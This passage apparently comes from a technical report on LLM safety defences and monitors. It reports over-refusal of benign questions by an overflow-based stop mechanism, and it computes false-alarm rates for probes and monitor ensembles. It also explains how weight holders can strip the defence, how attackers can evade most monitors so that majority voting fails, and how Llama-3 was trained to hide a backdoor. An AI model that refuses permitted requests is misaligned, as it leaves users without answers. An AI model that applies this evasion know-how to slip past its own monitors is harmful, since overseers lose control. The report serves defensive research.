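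False stops are a serious problem in some models. Llama-3.2-3B refused 36% of the questions in one set about everyday physical tasks. This was hard to predict from the calibration data, where the share of harmful prompts stopped exceeded the share of harmless ones by more than 97 percentage points for every model. Less than 3% of the harmless prompts in that data were therefore stopped.

The first step of the method may explain the discrepancy. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, 500 activations leave at least 3,596 independent directions unused. Other harmless prompts may well use some of these directions, especially prompts on different subjects. A larger and more varied sample of harmless prompts would reduce this risk but would also leave fewer directions to choose from.

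The accuracy figures are less reliable than the refusal figures. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 7% of questions correctly before the change, far below chance, and Falcon3-7B improved by almost 18 points afterwards. Altering one head is unlikely to have made Falcon that much better. Changes in how the models formatted their answers might explain both results.

GCG, the gradient-based attack on prompts, failed completely because the altered weights made its gradients undefined, an extreme form of gradient masking. More usefully, attack strings prepared on the unaltered model also failed on the altered one. But Katz and colleagues did not optimise any gradient-free attack against the altered model. The error could help such an attacker by showing exactly which prompts trigger the stop.

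Anyone who has the weights can remove the defence. Katz and colleagues point out that ordinary weights in these models have at most two digits, so someone could find the altered head by searching for values above 100,000 and disable it by setting those values to zero. The method therefore suits a model that a company runs on its own servers better than one whose weights anyone can download.

Running the method on a server raises other problems. The effect of an overflow depends on the software, and with one common setting, Llama-3 printed exclamation marks instead of stopping. The researchers processed one prompt at a time, but commercial systems usually process many users' prompts together, so one user's error could interrupt the others. The method could also conflict with protection against hardware faults. FT2, for example, replaces NaN values with zero, which might let the model keep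 answering.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most inputs to a public system are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a check catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. In a million inputs, the check catches 95 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, which is about 105 false alarms for each attack caught.

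In general, if a share p of inputs are attacks,

false alarms per attack caught = f(1 − p) / (tp)

Raising the detection rate t from 95% to 100% would reduce the ratio of false alarms to attacks caught only from 105 to 100. With t still at 95%, lowering the false alarm rate f from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the ratio to about 10.5. To get one false alarm per attack caught, f would have to be just under 0.01%.

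The preferred Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and caught 91.4% of short attacks. At one attack per 10,000 inputs, this would mean about 77 false alarms for each attack caught. Kramár and colleagues also tried a setting that put less weight on missed attacks. This lowered the false alarm rate to 0.21%, which would mean about 25 false alarms for each attack caught. But the probe's miss rate on short attacks rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, and it missed 70% of the rewritten attacks.

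How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after an input is flagged. If the prompt only goes to a second model, 100 false alarms per detection may be acceptable. Having a person review each one would take much more work. If the flag stops the answer, as an overflow does, then at the same rate 100 users lose an answer for every attack blocked.

A developer can fix the false alarm rate in advance by setting the threshold on a sample of ordinary inputs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports that all the monitors it tested kept to their set rate on harmful conversations. The monitors varied greatly in how much harm they caught, and they caught much more when the underlying classifier had been trained to classify unfinished answers. Calibration can therefore control false alarms, at least on inputs like those in the sample, but it cannot make up for a classifier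 that distinguishes harmful from harmless text poorly.

A monitor can be compared fairly with another monitor, or with the model's own behaviour, only at the same false alarm rate, because almost any monitor can catch more harmful inputs if it flags more inputs overall. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, at a matched false alarm rate, monitors of internal states offered no advantage over the model's own behaviour. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) also distinguishes detecting harmful inputs from validating behaviour. A good detection rate is not evidence that the model itself acts safely.

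### Flag if any monitor objects, or only if most do

The voting rule determines how combining monitors changes the detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose five monitors each catch 80% of attacks and flag 1% of ordinary inputs, and their errors are independent. The last column again assumes one attack per 10,000 inputs.

| Rule | Attacks caught | Ordinary inputs flagged | False alarms per attack caught |
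|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80% | 1% | 125 |
| Any of the five | 99.97% | 4.9% | 490 |
| At least three of the five | 94.2% | 0.001% | 0.1 |

If the monitors err independently, the majority rule catches more attacks than a single monitor and almost eliminates false alarms. This advantage disappears if the monitors all err on the same inputs.

An attacker can reverse this comparison by evading most of the monitors. Suppose four of the five monitors each flag an attack only 1% of the time, while the fifth flags it 80% of the time. The "any" rule catches about 81% of these attacks. The majority rule catches about 0.05%, because at least two of the other four monitors almost never flag the same attack as the fifth.

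This is roughly what happened when Chaudhary and Barez trained Llama-3 to hide its backdoor. Mahalanobis distance on the model's activations caught every triggered prompt, while the other three detectors caught 11%, 17% and 17%. The "any" rule therefore caught every triggered prompt too. A rule requiring three of the four detectors to agree would have needed at least two of the weak ones, so it could have caught at most 22.5% of triggered prompts.

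A developer who expects adaptive attackers therefore has good reason to use the "any" rule, but must set each monitor to flag fewer ordinary inputs to limit total false alarms. If five monitors each flag no more than 0.2% of ordinary inputs, together they cannot flag more than 1%, however their errors overlap. Chaudhary and Barez did not hold the total false alarm rate fixed, so the combination looks better in their comparison than it would under a fixed limit.

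Checking flagged inputs a second time can also reduce false alarms. If two independent checks each catch 95% of attacks and flag 1% of ordinary inputs, requiring both to flag an input cuts the false alarms per attack caught from 105 to about 1.1, while still catching 90% of attacks. Real checks are unlikely to be that independent. On harmless questions about cybersecurity, the false alarm rate rose from 0.7% to 6.7% for the preferred Gemini probe and from 0.3% to 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a student asking how a famous data breach happened could easily set off both.
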